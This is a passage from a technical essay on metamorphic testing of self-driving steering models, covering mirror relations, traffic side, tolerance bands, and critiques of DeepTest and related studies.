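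Training a network on flipped data teaches it the mirror relation, so it should do well on a mirror test. If it passes, the tester learns that the training worked as intended but learns little about whether the car steers well.

### A network that cannot tell left from right

Flipping images is also common in training image classifiers, but there the label stays the same, because a photograph of a ship still shows a ship when mirrored. Dudar and Semenov (2018), in *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks*, built this invariance into a convolutional network. The network slides small filters across an image, and each filter is symmetrical. For example, sliding the filter (1, 2, 1) along the row of pixels (0, 0, 3, 5, 1) gives (3, 11, 14). On the reversed row (1, 5, 3, 0, 0) it gives (14, 11, 3), the same numbers in reverse order. The network ends by keeping only the largest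 or the average value of each set of results, which does not depend on their order, so its output is identical for an image and its mirror image.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7% with about two thirds of the parameters. A steering model built the same way would have to give the same angle for a bend that needs 10 degrees left and for its mirror image, which needs 10 degrees right. If both bends are equally common, an angle of zero minimizes the average squared error, and the car leaves the road on both.

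The filters preserve the difference between left and right, but the last step discards it. Suppose the last step instead multiplies the three results by their positions, −1, 0 and 1, and adds the products. The original row then gives 14 − 3 = 11, and the reversed row gives 3 − 14 = −11. A network that ended this way would satisfy the mirror relation exactly, whatever values training gave its filters.

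### Guaranteed to pass, free to be wrong

There is a way to make any steering model satisfy the relation without redesigning it. Run the model f on the image and on its mirror image, and combine the results:

$$g(x) = \frac{f(x) - f(M(x))}{2}.$$

Mirroring an image twice restores it, so

$$g(M(x)) = \frac{f(M(x)) - f(x)}{2} = -g(x).$$

This holds for every f, even a useless one. Suppose a bend needs 10 degrees of steering to the right, and f outputs 4 degrees right on the image and 2 degrees left on its mirror image. Then g outputs 3 degrees right and 3 degrees left, which are exact opposites but both 7 degrees short.

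The same algebra shows which errors a mirror test can detect. Let $f^*$ be correct steering that satisfies the relation, and let e(x) = f(x) − $f^*$(x) be the model's error. The correct angles for an image and its mirror image cancel, so

$$f(x) + f(M(x)) = e(x) + e(M(x)).$$

The tester sees only the sum of the two errors. A model that steers 3 degrees too far to the right on both images has a sum of 6 degrees and fails at any tolerance below 6. A model that turns 3 degrees too sharply on both has errors of +3 on the right-hand bend and −3 on the left-hand one, so it passes with a sum of zero. The mirror test therefore detects a bias to one side, but it misses models that turn too sharply or too gently in both directions, or that steer the wrong way on both images.

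*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) reports something close to steering the wrong way in both versions. The researchers used a simulator to test three models that take in video and a written description of a person and steer a robot to follow that person. When a simulated knock turned the robot to one side, they rendered the same moment again with the knock going the other way and every earlier frame identical. To get back to its target, the robot should turn against the knock both times. The table shows what the robot did in 486 such events in one set of buildings.

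| Model | Turned against the knock both times | Turned with the knock both times | Turned the same way both times, or did not turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 27.0% | 18.5% | 54.5% |
| LightNav-0 | 46.3% | 10.5% | 43.2% |
| OmTrackVLA | 47.9% | 4.3% | 47.8% |

A relation that only required the turn to reverse when the knock reverses would accept the pairs in both of the first two columns. For Uni-NaVid, two in five of the accepted pairs would be turns in the wrong direction. When the person was out of view in both versions, its share of wrong pairs was 25 percentage points higher than its share of right ones. The researchers could tell the two columns apart because they had caused the knock and knew which way the robot should turn. They later retrained Uni-NaVid on a small amount of extra data, and the retrained models mostly turned against the knock when the person was out of view.

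Their test also avoids a problem with flipping a camera image, which reverses everything in it. The test reverses the knock but leaves the building unchanged, so writing stays legible and the furniture stays in place.

### Scenes that spoil the symmetry

On an empty bend in a single-track road, the plain relation is sound if the car is symmetrical. If its wheels are slightly out of line and it needs 1 degree of right steering to go straight, the correct angles for a 10-degree right bend and its mirror image are 11 degrees right and 9 degrees left. These sum to 2 degrees right instead of zero, an error of twice the misalignment that a tolerance can allow for.

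If a picture is its own mirror image, the relation becomes f(x) = −f(x), so the only permitted angle is zero. That is right for a straight road. But if a fallen tree trunk lies across the exact middle of the road with equal gaps on either side, a good driver swerves left or right, while a car that satisfies the relation drives into the trunk. Both swerves are safe and they mirror each other, so the set of safe angles is still symmetrical, but the relation fails because it requires a single answer. Photographs are almost never perfectly symmetrical, but when one is close to it, a model may have good reason to swerve to the same side for both the photograph and its mirror image.

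The plain relation fails far more often on two-way roads. Where traffic keeps right, a car on a straight road sits in the right-hand lane and steers at zero degrees. In the mirrored image it sits in the left-hand lane, with oncoming vehicles passing on its right. The relation again requires zero degrees, which keeps the car on the wrong side of the road, whereas a good driver would steer right as soon as there was a gap. Samak and his colleagues had this problem on their third course, a mountain road where the car had to stay in its lane. Flipping a frame put the car in the other lane, so they did not use flipping on that course.

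The conflict is plainer at a roundabout. Where traffic keeps right, drivers enter by steering right and go round anticlockwise. If an empty roundabout looks the same in the mirror and entering it needs 15 degrees to the right, the relation still permits only zero, which takes the car over the central island. If there is other traffic, the mirrored image shows it circulating clockwise. That scene does not occur on American roads, so no steering angle is correct for an American model. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the relation is incorrect for the empty roundabout and extrinsic for the busy one.

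Mirroring can also make writing in an image unreadable. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on a road. The researchers instead mirror a simplified map of the scene, which has no lettering. Arrows usually remain correct, since a sign for a left-hand bend becomes a sign for a right-hand bend and matches the mirrored road. A tester who needs legible signs can flip the image and then paste the original lettering back. It would be odd for lettering to have much effect on the steering of a model that only follows the lane, so a violation that disappears once the lettering is restored would be worth knowing about.

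An off-centre camera is easy to overlook because nothing in the image looks wrong. Suppose the camera sits 20 centimetres to the left of the car's centre line and the car is in the middle of its lane. The model has learned that this view means the car is well placed. In the flipped image, the camera appears to be 20 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre, 40 centimetres from its usual position. A model that corrected this over 10 metres, as Samak's group assumed for its side cameras, would steer about 2.3 degrees to the left. That is a reasonable response to the image, but it exceeds the 1.39 degrees that Deng and colleagues allowed. A camera that points 1 degree to the side causes a similar problem, because the flipped view is 2 degrees away from the usual one. A tester who knows how the camera is mounted can correct for either problem, but *MirrorDuo* notes that this information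 is often missing in imitation learning.

### Reversing the traffic side as well

A mirrored scene from a country that drives on the right is a scene from a country that drives on the left. The plain relation reverses the picture and leaves the rule of the road alone, which makes it a false requirement wherever traffic side affects the steering. The remedy is to treat the traffic side as part of the input. Let s be +1 where traffic keeps right and −1 where it keeps left. The relation becomes

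$$f(M(x), -s) = -f(x, s).$$

On the straight two-way road, zero degrees is now right in both versions, because a car in the left-hand lane is where it should be when s is −1. On the empty roundabout, the image is the same both times but s is not, so the model can steer 15 degrees right in one case and 15 degrees left in the other. The construction that satisfies the relation automatically changes to match:

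$$g(x, s) = \frac{f(x, s) - f(M(x), -s)}{2}.$$

The side of the road a car must use doesn't depend on where its driver sits. Eastern Eye reports that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses left-hand-drive Jaguars in London. These cars still have to keep left. The tester should reverse the rule of the road and can usually ignore the position of the steering wheel.

The repaired relation needs a model that accepts s, and the Udacity networks accept only images. For those networks, the tester has to restrict the inputs to scenes where traffic side makes no difference, such as single-track roads or lane-keeping on a one-way carriageway. Lane markings can still cause problems on a one-way carriageway, because American ones have a yellow line along the left edge and a white line along the right, and mirroring swaps them. A network that uses the yellow line to find the left edge will go wrong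 on the mirrored image, even though the cue is reliable on every road the network is meant for.

Adding s is also not enough if the model has only driven on the right. It has never received s = −1 in training, so the test would run it under conditions its developers never intended. They could fix this by adding flipped frames to the training data, with both the steering angle and s negated. Unlike ordinary flipping, this would have been safe on Samak's mountain road.

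Changing s also doesn't account for every difference between countries' traffic rules. American drivers may usually turn right at a red light after stopping. The mirrored rule would allow a left turn at a red light, which is illegal in Britain. Setting s to −1 therefore describes an imaginary country that drives on the left but otherwise has American rules. The repaired relation is still useful for testing lane following and roundabouts, but a model could satisfy it in every test and still be unfit to drive in London.

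### American recordings on Queensland highways

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (November 2025), Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues used real data to test how far mirrored recordings go towards preparing a model for driving on the other side of the road. They trained PilotNet, NVIDIA's small steering network, and a deeper ResNet on American driving recordings published by NVIDIA. For the Australian data, they picked 30,000 frames with varied steering from just over five hours of highway driving in Queensland. They shrank every frame to 200 by 66 pixels.

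Each network went through four kinds of training, with these errors on Australian roads:

| Training | PilotNet, mean squared error | PilotNet, square root | ResNet, mean squared error | ResNet, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 18.5° | 359.57 | 19.0° |
| Flipped American images | 930.03 | 30.5° | 824.27 | 28.7° |
| American images, then Australian | 4.17 | 2.0° | 4.18 | 2.0° |
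| Flipped American images, then Australian | 3.51 | 1.9° | 3.88 | 2.0° |

Training on flipped images alone did much worse than training on unflipped ones. Training on flipped images and then on Australian ones did best. Its mean squared error was 16% lower for PilotNet and 7% lower for ResNet than that of the same procedure without flipping. PilotNet's improvement amounts to less than 0.2 degrees. These are presumably steering-wheel angles, since some predictions reached 80 degrees. The difference at the tyres would then be around a hundredth of a degree.

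The researchers attribute the poor result of flipping alone to mirrored signs, mirrored text and the car's reversed position in its lane. Text seems an unlikely cause, because hardly any of it would be legible at 200 by 66 pixels. The reversed lane position should have helped, because the network would encounter it in Australia.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers may not have negated the steering angles when they flipped the images. They describe the flipping but do not mention negation. If the angles kept their original signs, the networks learned to steer left on right-hand bends. The results are consistent with this. After training on flipped images, the correlation between predicted and actual steering was −0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet, so the networks tended to steer the wrong way. Reversing the sign of every prediction would turn these into +0.47 and +0.55, about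 as good as the best networks in the study, which reached 0.44 and 0.55. This is not proof, because PilotNet's correlation was also slightly negative (−0.18) after training on unflipped images. But the possible error makes the study weak evidence against training on mirrored images with properly negated angles.

The two successful rows also need caution. A prediction with correlation r has a mean squared error of at least (1 − r²) times the variance of the true angles. With an error of 3.51 and a correlation of 0.44, that variance is at most about 4.4. A network that ignored the picture and always output the average angle would have an error equal to the variance, so PilotNet's 4.17 after ordinary retraining is at best slightly better. The paper's table labels figures such as 0.44 as correlations, but its text treats them as slopes of a fitted line. If they are slopes, the limit on the variance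 rises to about 7. Highways are mostly straight, so a small error is easy to get there.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of traffic side, because the American and Australian recordings differ in camera, scenery and road markings as well. Retraining on Australian images adapts a network to all of these differences at once. Testing the American networks on new recordings from another right-hand-traffic country would have helped to show how much of the 18-degree error came from driving on the left.

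The study also measured which parts of the image influenced the predictions. Before any Australian training, 75% of PilotNet's attention was to the left of its lane when it had been trained on flipped images, compared with 25% when it had been trained on unflipped ones. The researchers treat attention to the left as a sign of adaptation to left-hand traffic, but the network with the most attention there steered worst.

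### Wayve in America and Waymo in London

Companies that have moved between left- and right-hand traffic describe collecting local data, and much of what they had to learn could not have come from mirrored images. Wayve, a British company, trained its driving model in the UK and then took it to the United States. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, which reports the company's own figures, performance was poor at first and improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving. Another 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement, and the model performed roughly as well as it had in the UK. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the result more cautiously, as approaching UK performance, and adds that collecting the 500 hours took eight weeks.

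Some of that training must have gone into learning to drive on the other side of the road, but the model also had to learn about four-way stops, turning right at a red light and joining freeways from short slip roads. Wayve's next move, to Germany, gives a rough idea of how much the side matters. With no German training, the model performed three times better on arrival there than it had on arrival in America. By then it had learned from American roads, where traffic also keeps right. Wayve credits the variety of the data, but the American recordings added both variety and right-hand traffic, so both explanations are plausible.

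Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, says that Wayve has since driven in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan without tuning the model for each city. Traffic keeps left in Japan and right in North America, so a single model can evidently handle both. Its training data came from over 70 countries, however, so it probably included plenty of real driving on each side.

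The plain mirror relation is more reasonable for a model like this than for an American one. If the image shows which side other traffic is using, the model can infer the local rule and should treat a mirrored street in Chicago as one where people drive on the left. On an empty road with few clues, it would still need to have the country given as an input or stored from earlier.

Waymo has been adapting its cars in the opposite direction, from American roads to London's. Waymo (2026) said in April that it had tested the cars on a closed course, that trained drivers had covered tens of thousands of miles in them on London's roads, and that it had used those miles to train the software in a simulated London. The software then began driving there itself, with a specialist behind the wheel. Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, reports that the cars have more to learn than how to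 drive on the left. Sirens and the light patterns on emergency vehicles differ from city to city, and flipping a recording from Phoenix would not supply London's.

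## How wide a tolerance must be and what it lets through

Even when a relation is sound, as the mirror relation is on an empty single-track road, the tester must set two limits. One is an input range for the change to the image, such as fog in which a driver can still see at least 70 metres. The other is an output tolerance ε for the model's answer, such as 2 degrees.

Adjusting the tolerance ε is a poor way to correct a limit on fog thickness, and vice versa. Raising ε to accept the correct slowdown in thick fog would also let through errors of the same size in thin fog. If a model's steering varies by a harmless half a degree whenever the image changes at all, ε is too small, and thinner fog will not stop the false alarms.

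### Two good answers can be far apart

Suppose that any steering angle within a of the right one is acceptable. Let d be the difference between the right angles for the original and changed images, after the tester has applied $T_{\text{out}}$ (in a mirror test, after reversing the sign). A model can be off by a in one direction on the original image and by a in the other direction on the changed one, and both outputs are still acceptable. They can therefore differ by as much as d + 2a, so the tester needs

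$$\varepsilon \ge d + 2a.$$

With any smaller tolerance, a model that steers acceptably on both images can violate the relation. For example, let a be 1 degree at the tyres and let the right angle be 10 degrees in both clear weather and fog, so d is zero. A model that predicts 9 degrees on the clear image and 11 on the foggy one is within 1 degree of the right angle both times, but it fails at any tolerance below 2 degrees. If the right angle shifts by 0.4 degrees, as it did for the driver who took the bend more slowly in the rain, ε has to be at least 2.4 degrees.

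The 1 degree figure is only an illustration. The value of a has to come from outside the test, for example from how people drive or how much room the lane leaves.

### What a passing model can get wrong

Now suppose that the original output is acceptable and the model passes. The original output is within a of its right angle, the two right angles are d apart, and the two outputs are at most ε apart. With $y_2$ for the right angle on the changed image, the error there can be as large as the sum of the three:

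$$\left|f(T_{\text{in}}(x)) - y_2\right| \le a + d + \varepsilon.$$

At the smallest tolerance that avoids all false alarms, a model whose original output is acceptable can pass with an error of up to 3a + 2d on the transformed image. When a is 1 degree and d is zero, that is 3 degrees, three times the acceptable error. For example, the model might predict 11 degrees on the clear image and 13 on the foggy one when the correct angle is 10. If the original output is also unacceptable, the error has no limit, because both outputs can be wrong by the same amount.

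A tester who can put up with some false alarms can choose a smaller ε. The table assumes that a is 1 degree, d is zero, and acceptable errors are equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 degree of the right angle, independently on the two images. The last column is for a model whose output on the original image is acceptable and whose error on the changed image is exactly 2 degrees.

| Tolerance ε | Acceptable pairs flagged | Largest error that can pass | 2-degree errors caught |
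|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 56% | 1.5° | 100% |
| 1° | 25% | 2° | 100% |
| 1.5° | 6% | 2.5° | 75% |
| 2° | 0% | 3° | 50% |
| 3° | 0% | 4° | 0% |

Real errors are probably not independent, because most of the picture is the same in both images. A model that steers slightly too far left on the clear image will often do the same on the foggy one, so the second column probably overstates the false alarms. A tester could use this to justify a tolerance below 2a, but would need evidence of how closely the errors on the two images agree.

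The same trade-off exists in scientific computing. Li, Yang and colleagues prove in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) that it follows from using a single threshold for both faulty and correct programs. They call a fault whose effect is smaller than the tolerance a "tolerance fault". The literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) cites an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which tests with a smaller tolerance detected more faults.

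A correct scientific program may slightly break an exact law of physics because it divides space into a grid. A finer grid often shrinks this discrepancy, so the tester can tighten ε. Testers of steering models lack this option. They need the allowance *a* because several steering angles are safe, and a better model does not change that.

### Comparing with the driver's angle instead

If a human driver's angle is available for the original image, the tester can compare it with the model's output on the changed image. Suppose first that the driver's angle is exactly right. An acceptable output then differs from it by at most a + d, so ε can be a + d, and the largest error that can pass is a + 2d. If a is 1 degree and d is zero, a tolerance of 1 degree accepts every acceptable output and no others. The tolerance can be smaller than when comparing two model outputs because only one of the angles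 comes from the model.

The advantage disappears if the driver's angle is only one of the acceptable ones, because it may then also be off by a. The necessary tolerance returns to d + 2a and the worst passing error to 3a + 2d. Averaging the angles of several drivers on the same stretch of road would bring the reference closer to the middle of the acceptable range, but public recordings seldom include repeated drives of the same stretch.

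Tian and colleagues introduce their relation as a comparison between two outputs of the model, but the rule they apply compares the model's output with the driver's steering angle. Comparison with the driver is more useful for judging whether the car is safe, because only it can detect a bias that is the same in clear weather and fog. Comparing the model's own outputs is more useful for finding out whether the fog caused an error.

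### Absolute or relative

So far ε has been a fixed number of degrees. A relative tolerance is a percentage of the steering angle, which allows for 1 degree being a large part of the angle in a gentle bend and a small part in a tight one. But it works poorly near zero, where steering angles are most of the time. Barker (2015) points out in *PEP 485*, the proposal that gave Python its function for approximate equality, that no value is small relative to zero. Two angles on opposite sides of zero also fail a relative comparison, however small they are.

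Barker's solution is to accept a difference if it is within either a relative or an absolute tolerance, whichever is larger. Here are the verdicts for 2 degrees, for 10% of the larger angle, and for the two together:

| Original | Changed | Within 2°? | Within 10%? | Within the larger of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° right | 0.1° left | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5° right | 6° right | Yes | No | Yes |
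| 24° right | 21.8° right | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5° right | 8° right | No | No | No |

Testers should also check how their software combines the relative and absolute tolerances. NumPy, a widely used Python package, adds them, so at 20 degrees these settings would allow a difference of 4 degrees, not 2. Barker set the default absolute tolerance to zero because no single value suits every use, and too large a default would pass tests that should fail.

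A purely relative tolerance can be very strict. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering models in the CARLA simulator and compared each model's errors on recorded driving with how often it completed its trips when it drove. One error measure was the share of frames on which the model's steering angle differed from the expert's by at least 10% of the expert's angle. A model that completed 96% of its trips in the town where it had trained still missed by that much on 89% of frames.

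In 12 comparisons, the measure identified the best driver ten times, compared with six for mean squared error. A relative tolerance can therefore help to choose between models even when nearly all of them would fail it.

An absolute tolerance suits the geometry better as a pass mark because, at small angles, an extra degree at the tyres bends the car's path by about the same amount on a straight road as on a curve. Cars usually take tight bends more slowly, so they have more time to correct an error. That is some reason to allow a larger error there, and the combined rule allows this without failing every test on a straight road.

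### One frame or the whole drive

A test on video produces a difference for every frame, and the tester can check each difference or their average. Zhang and colleagues, who added snow to scenes from the Udacity simulator in 2025, set one tolerance for single frames and another for outputs averaged over a short window, but do not explain how they chose either. *MarMot* (2023), a tool that checks metamorphic relations while a car is driving, also combines recent frames so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm. It gives the latest frame full weight, the one before it half, the one before that a third, and so on. Over ten frames these weights add up to about 2.9, so a tolerance chosen for a single frame would be far too strict for the combined score.

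Suppose the tolerance is 2 degrees and the test covers ten frames, or half a second of the Udacity recordings. Three models differ between the original and changed video as follows:

| Difference on the ten frames | Frames outside 2° | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alternately 3° right and 3° left | 10 | 0° |
| 1.5° right throughout | 0 | 1.5° right |
| None on nine frames, 12° right on one | 1 | 1.2° right |

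All three models pass on the average and only the second passes on every frame, but the second may be the most worrying if the difference continues. Codevilla's group argues that random errors may only make a car weave slightly, while a steady bias to one side eventually causes a crash. A car can tolerate a larger error for a twentieth of a second than for ten seconds, so the average needs a smaller value of a. If a steady error of up to 0.3 degrees is acceptable and d is zero, the tolerance on the average should be 0.6 degrees. The second and third models would then fail.

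Codevilla's group also describes two models with similar average errors, one of which completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one. Apart from a large error by the second model during a turn, there was little in the recordings to indicate that it would crash.

The argument about steady bias has less support in their data. They expected the sum of each model's signed errors over successive frames, weighted by speed, to predict how well the model drove better than the ordinary absolute error did, but it did not, possibly because a recording follows the expert's path whatever the model predicts. On a real road, when a model drifts to the right, the lane moves left in its camera view, and the model may correct itself.

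No way of combining steering errors across frames has proved a reliable substitute for a driving test. In Codevilla's experiment, the correlation with completed trips was 0.39 for mean squared error, 0.61 for absolute error, 0.64 for the relative measure and 0.65 for a measure that sorted each angle into left, straight or right. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a newer model on longer routes with traffic. They used a driving score that also penalised collisions and other infractions. Its correlation with the relative measure was 0.56, and with the sorted angles 0.22.

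Sorting the steering angles into categories also acts as a tolerance, but an inconsistent one. With the threshold of 0.5 that Aich and her colleagues used, commands of 0.49 and 0.51 count as different, while −0.49 and 0.49 both count as straight.

### More room on one side

The tolerance need not be the same in both directions. In the braking example, a tolerance wide enough to accept the slowdown from 25 to 18.9 m/s also passed a car that sped up by as much. Suppose the added rain ranges from a drizzle, in which 25 m/s is still safe, to the downpour in the example, and speeds within a = 0.5 m/s of the right one are acceptable. A decrease needs a tolerance of 6.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.1 m/s, but an increase needs no more than 2a, or 1 m/s, because the added rain never raises the right speed. If the car drove at 25 m/s before the rain was added, a rule with these two limits would accept new speeds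 from 17.9 to 26 m/s.

When a test compares two outputs, the tolerance can differ between left and right only if the correct steering angle itself moves in a known direction. For a car with a ditch close on its right and an empty lane on its left, an error of 1 degree to the right or 2 degrees to the left might be acceptable. If the original output is 2 degrees too far left and the changed one is 1 degree too far right, the angle has shifted 3 degrees towards the ditch, though both outputs are acceptable. The opposite shift can be just as large, so the tolerance has to be 3 degrees both ways. A tester who compares an output with a correct reference angle can use the limits of 1 and 2 degrees directly.

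### Graded deviations in a laptop-repair robot

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) sets out both limits more openly than most studies. The researchers tested three object detectors that find screws for a robot that replaces the screens of used laptops at the Danish Technological Institute. A search algorithm looked for small, soft-edged patches of colour that disturbed the detectors. For the input range, the researchers limited each patch to a radius of 8 to 80 pixels and a shift of at most 48 in each colour, on a scale of 0 to 255. They based these limits on industrial practice and discussions with their partners.

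They then looked at the images on which the detector still found everything correctly, and measured how much its confidence and the overlap between its boxes and the true ones had changed. Both run from 0 to 1. They called a change of up to 0.01 minor, up to 0.05 small, up to 0.10 moderate and anything above that large. Only moderate and large changes counted as violations, so ε was 0.05. They say the cut-off depends on context and that domain experts should choose it, with stricter limits where safety is at stake.

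Because they published the number of cases in each grade, a reader who disagrees with 0.05 can work out the violation rate at another cut-off. For confidence, the rates are:

| Detector's training images | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 65.1% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Screws and other objects | 57.3% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Extended set with screw fixtures | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

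The detectors rank in the same order at every cut-off, so the value of ε hardly matters when choosing between them. It does matter when deciding whether the first detector is good enough, because that detector's rate varies ninefold across the cut-offs. These rates don't estimate how often the robot would have trouble in normal work, because the algorithm was searching for harmful patches.

The tolerance is symmetric, which works poorly for overlap. A box whose overlap improves from 0.80 to 0.92 counts as a violation, as does one whose overlap falls by the same amount. And a box that moves from slightly left of a screw to equally far right of it has the same overlap, so the test records no change.

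An expert could also justify the cut-off by working back from the robot's tools. The researchers' example of a large change is an overlap that falls from 0.92 to 0.78. If the box keeps its size and only slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is (1 − s)/(1 + s), so the box's offset grows from 4% to 12% of its width. On a screw head 5 millimetres across, the offset grows from 0.2 to 0.6 millimetres. If the robot aims for the middle of the box, an engineer can test whether the screwdriver still engages when it is 0.6 millimetres off centre.

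## The tolerance bands of DeepTest and DeepRoad

Later steering tests modelled their tolerances on those of two tools from 2018, DeepTest and DeepRoad. DeepTest bases each model's tolerance band on the size of that model's existing errors, while DeepRoad allows every model the same number of degrees. Neither band is based on how far a car can stray within its lane, and the width of each is hard to work out.

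### A band made from the model's own errors

Tian and colleagues dropped strict equality because several steering angles can be safe, so an exact rule would raise many false alarms. They replaced it with a tolerance based on how far the network's predictions already miss the human driver's angles on ordinary images. A miss of similar size on a rainy image is weak evidence that the rain made the prediction worse.

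Let $\hat{\theta}_i$ be the driver's angle for image i and $\theta_{ti}$ the model's prediction on the changed version. The rule is

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's mean squared error on the original images and the tester chooses λ. Taking square roots gives

$$|\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti}| \le \sqrt{\lambda}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}}.$$

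At λ = 5, the model's steering angle may differ from the driver's by up to 2.24 times the model's root-mean-square error. Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the tolerance band 3.16 times as wide.

The rule does not use the model's prediction on the original image, so a model can violate it on a rainy image even if its error on the sunny original was just as large. At λ = 5, at most a fifth of the original images can violate the rule, because no larger share can have squared errors above five times the mean. The rule is much stricter at λ = 1, where about a third of the original images would fail if the errors followed a normal distribution.

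DeepTest reports that, for simple changes such as blurring, the mean squared error was 0.41 on the images that violated the rule and 0.035 on their originals. The low error on the originals is reassuring because it means the models had mostly done well on those scenes before the change.

### From 39,690 reports to 3,464

The number of reported faults depends heavily on λ. These are the totals for the three models:

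| λ | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 23,391 |
| 2 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 | 6,778 |
| 3 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 2,414 |
| 5 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 330 |
| 7 | 287 | 3,732 | 721 | 89 |
| 10 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3 |

The paper's running text swaps the λ = 5 counts for rain and fog, but its two tables agree with each other. The guided search stacks several changes on one image, looking for combinations that activate new parts of the network. The simple changes are brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation.

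Widening the band from λ = 1 to λ = 10 removes 99% of the rain violations but only 69% of the fog violations. Fog produces about one and a half times as many violations as rain at λ = 1 and 44 times as many at λ = 10. The models' largest errors were evidently in fog, whichever λ is used. But Tian and colleagues do not say how many rainy or foggy images they tested, so we cannot convert the counts into rates.

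One of their other counts must be a mistake, because a wider band cannot produce more violations. At the most lenient setting for simple changes, violations rise from 3,376 at λ = 3 to 4,884 at λ = 4, then drop to 641 at λ = 5. The fog count at λ = 4 is also 4,884, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong column.

### The 130 false alarms

At λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 faults. When Tian and colleagues checked them by eye, they found 130 false alarms, or 2%. The rate varied by type of change:

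| Change | Reports | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |

The low overall figure is largely due to the Rambo model in fog, which accounts for 4,112 of the reports, nearly two thirds of the total. In rain, Rambo produced only 27 reports, and 11 of those were false alarms.

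Two percent false alarms is a good result, but it doesn't show that 5 was the right choice of λ. DeepTest gives no reason for choosing 5, and it checks only flagged images, so it has no estimate of missed faults. Lowering λ from 5 to 3 adds 742 reports in rain and 1,004 in fog, and checking these would have been useful. A λ of 5 was too lenient if most of them were real faults, but about right or even too strict if most were acceptable steering.

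### A filter that can hide the worst failures

For the simple changes, Tian's group added a second threshold, which can be called η to keep it apart from the output tolerance. They computed the model's mean squared error for each change at each strength, such as a rotation of 30 degrees, and kept the change only if

$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{changed}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}| \le \eta.$$

The filter is meant to exclude changes that alter the correct angle, such as large rotations. The researchers tried values of η from 0.01 to 0.05. At λ = 5, the count of simple faults rises from 95 at the strictest setting to 641 at the most lenient. The published count of 330 was obtained with η = 0.03.

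The average error also rises when the correct angle stays the same but the model predicts it badly. Suppose brightening the image makes one model steer off the road in half of all scenes. Its average error jumps, so the filter drops brightening from the test and the tool reports no brightness faults. If another model fails on only one brightened image in fifty, the filter keeps brightening in the test and the tool counts every failure. The published breakdown has no entry for Rambo under contrast or for Chauffeur under rotation, so a reader cannot tell whether the model passed or the filter removed the change.

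In a retraining experiment, fog raised Epoch's listed error from 0.10 to 0.18. If those figures are taken at face value, the rise of 0.08 exceeds every value of η the researchers tried, so the filter would have excluded fog for this model. Fog stayed in the test only because they exempted rain, fog and the guided search from the filter. Those three together supplied 95% of the 6,339 reports.

DeepTest exempts rain and fog from its filter because they don't change the correct steering angle. The same reasoning applies to brightness, contrast and blur, none of which moves the road within the picture. A tester could separate these changes from those that do move the road before running any model, and set an input range for the second group. This would replace the filter without using a model's failures to choose its tests. DeepTest also exempts its guided search, for the more practical reason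 that the search applies several changes to one image and a single change can't be filtered out. Some of those combinations may have altered the correct angle, which could explain part of the search's higher false alarm rate.

### How wide is the band?

On the scale that Tian and colleagues use, where 1 means 25 degrees at the front wheels, the errors they list give these bands at λ = 5:

| Model | Listed error | Band at λ = 5 |
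|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7° |

These tolerances are very large. With its tyres turned by 13.7 degrees, a car with a 2.85-metre wheelbase drives in a circle of about 12 metres radius. Chauffeur could predict straight ahead while the driver was making that turn and still pass. At λ = 10, Epoch's band is 25 degrees, so on a straight road even a prediction of full lock would satisfy the rule.

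The listed errors are probably root-mean-square errors, though, not mean squared errors. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, report that Rambo came second in the Udacity challenge with a root-mean-square error of 0.056 on the final test data, behind a winning score of 0.0512. DeepTest's table gives Rambo a "Reported MSE" of 0.06, which looks like the same number rounded. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, confirm that the challenge scored entries by root-mean-square error. One of their networks scored 0.19, which they describe as not much better than predicting zero for every image. If 0.06 were a mean squared error, its root would be 0.245, and Rambo would probably have done worse than a model that predicted zero for every image.

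The errors that Tian's group measured for itself are close to the reported ones, so they are presumably roots too. Chauffeur's mean squared error is then 0.0036, and the band at λ = 5 shrinks from 13.7 degrees to

$$25 \times \sqrt{5 \times 0.0036} \approx 3.4 \text{ degrees}.$$

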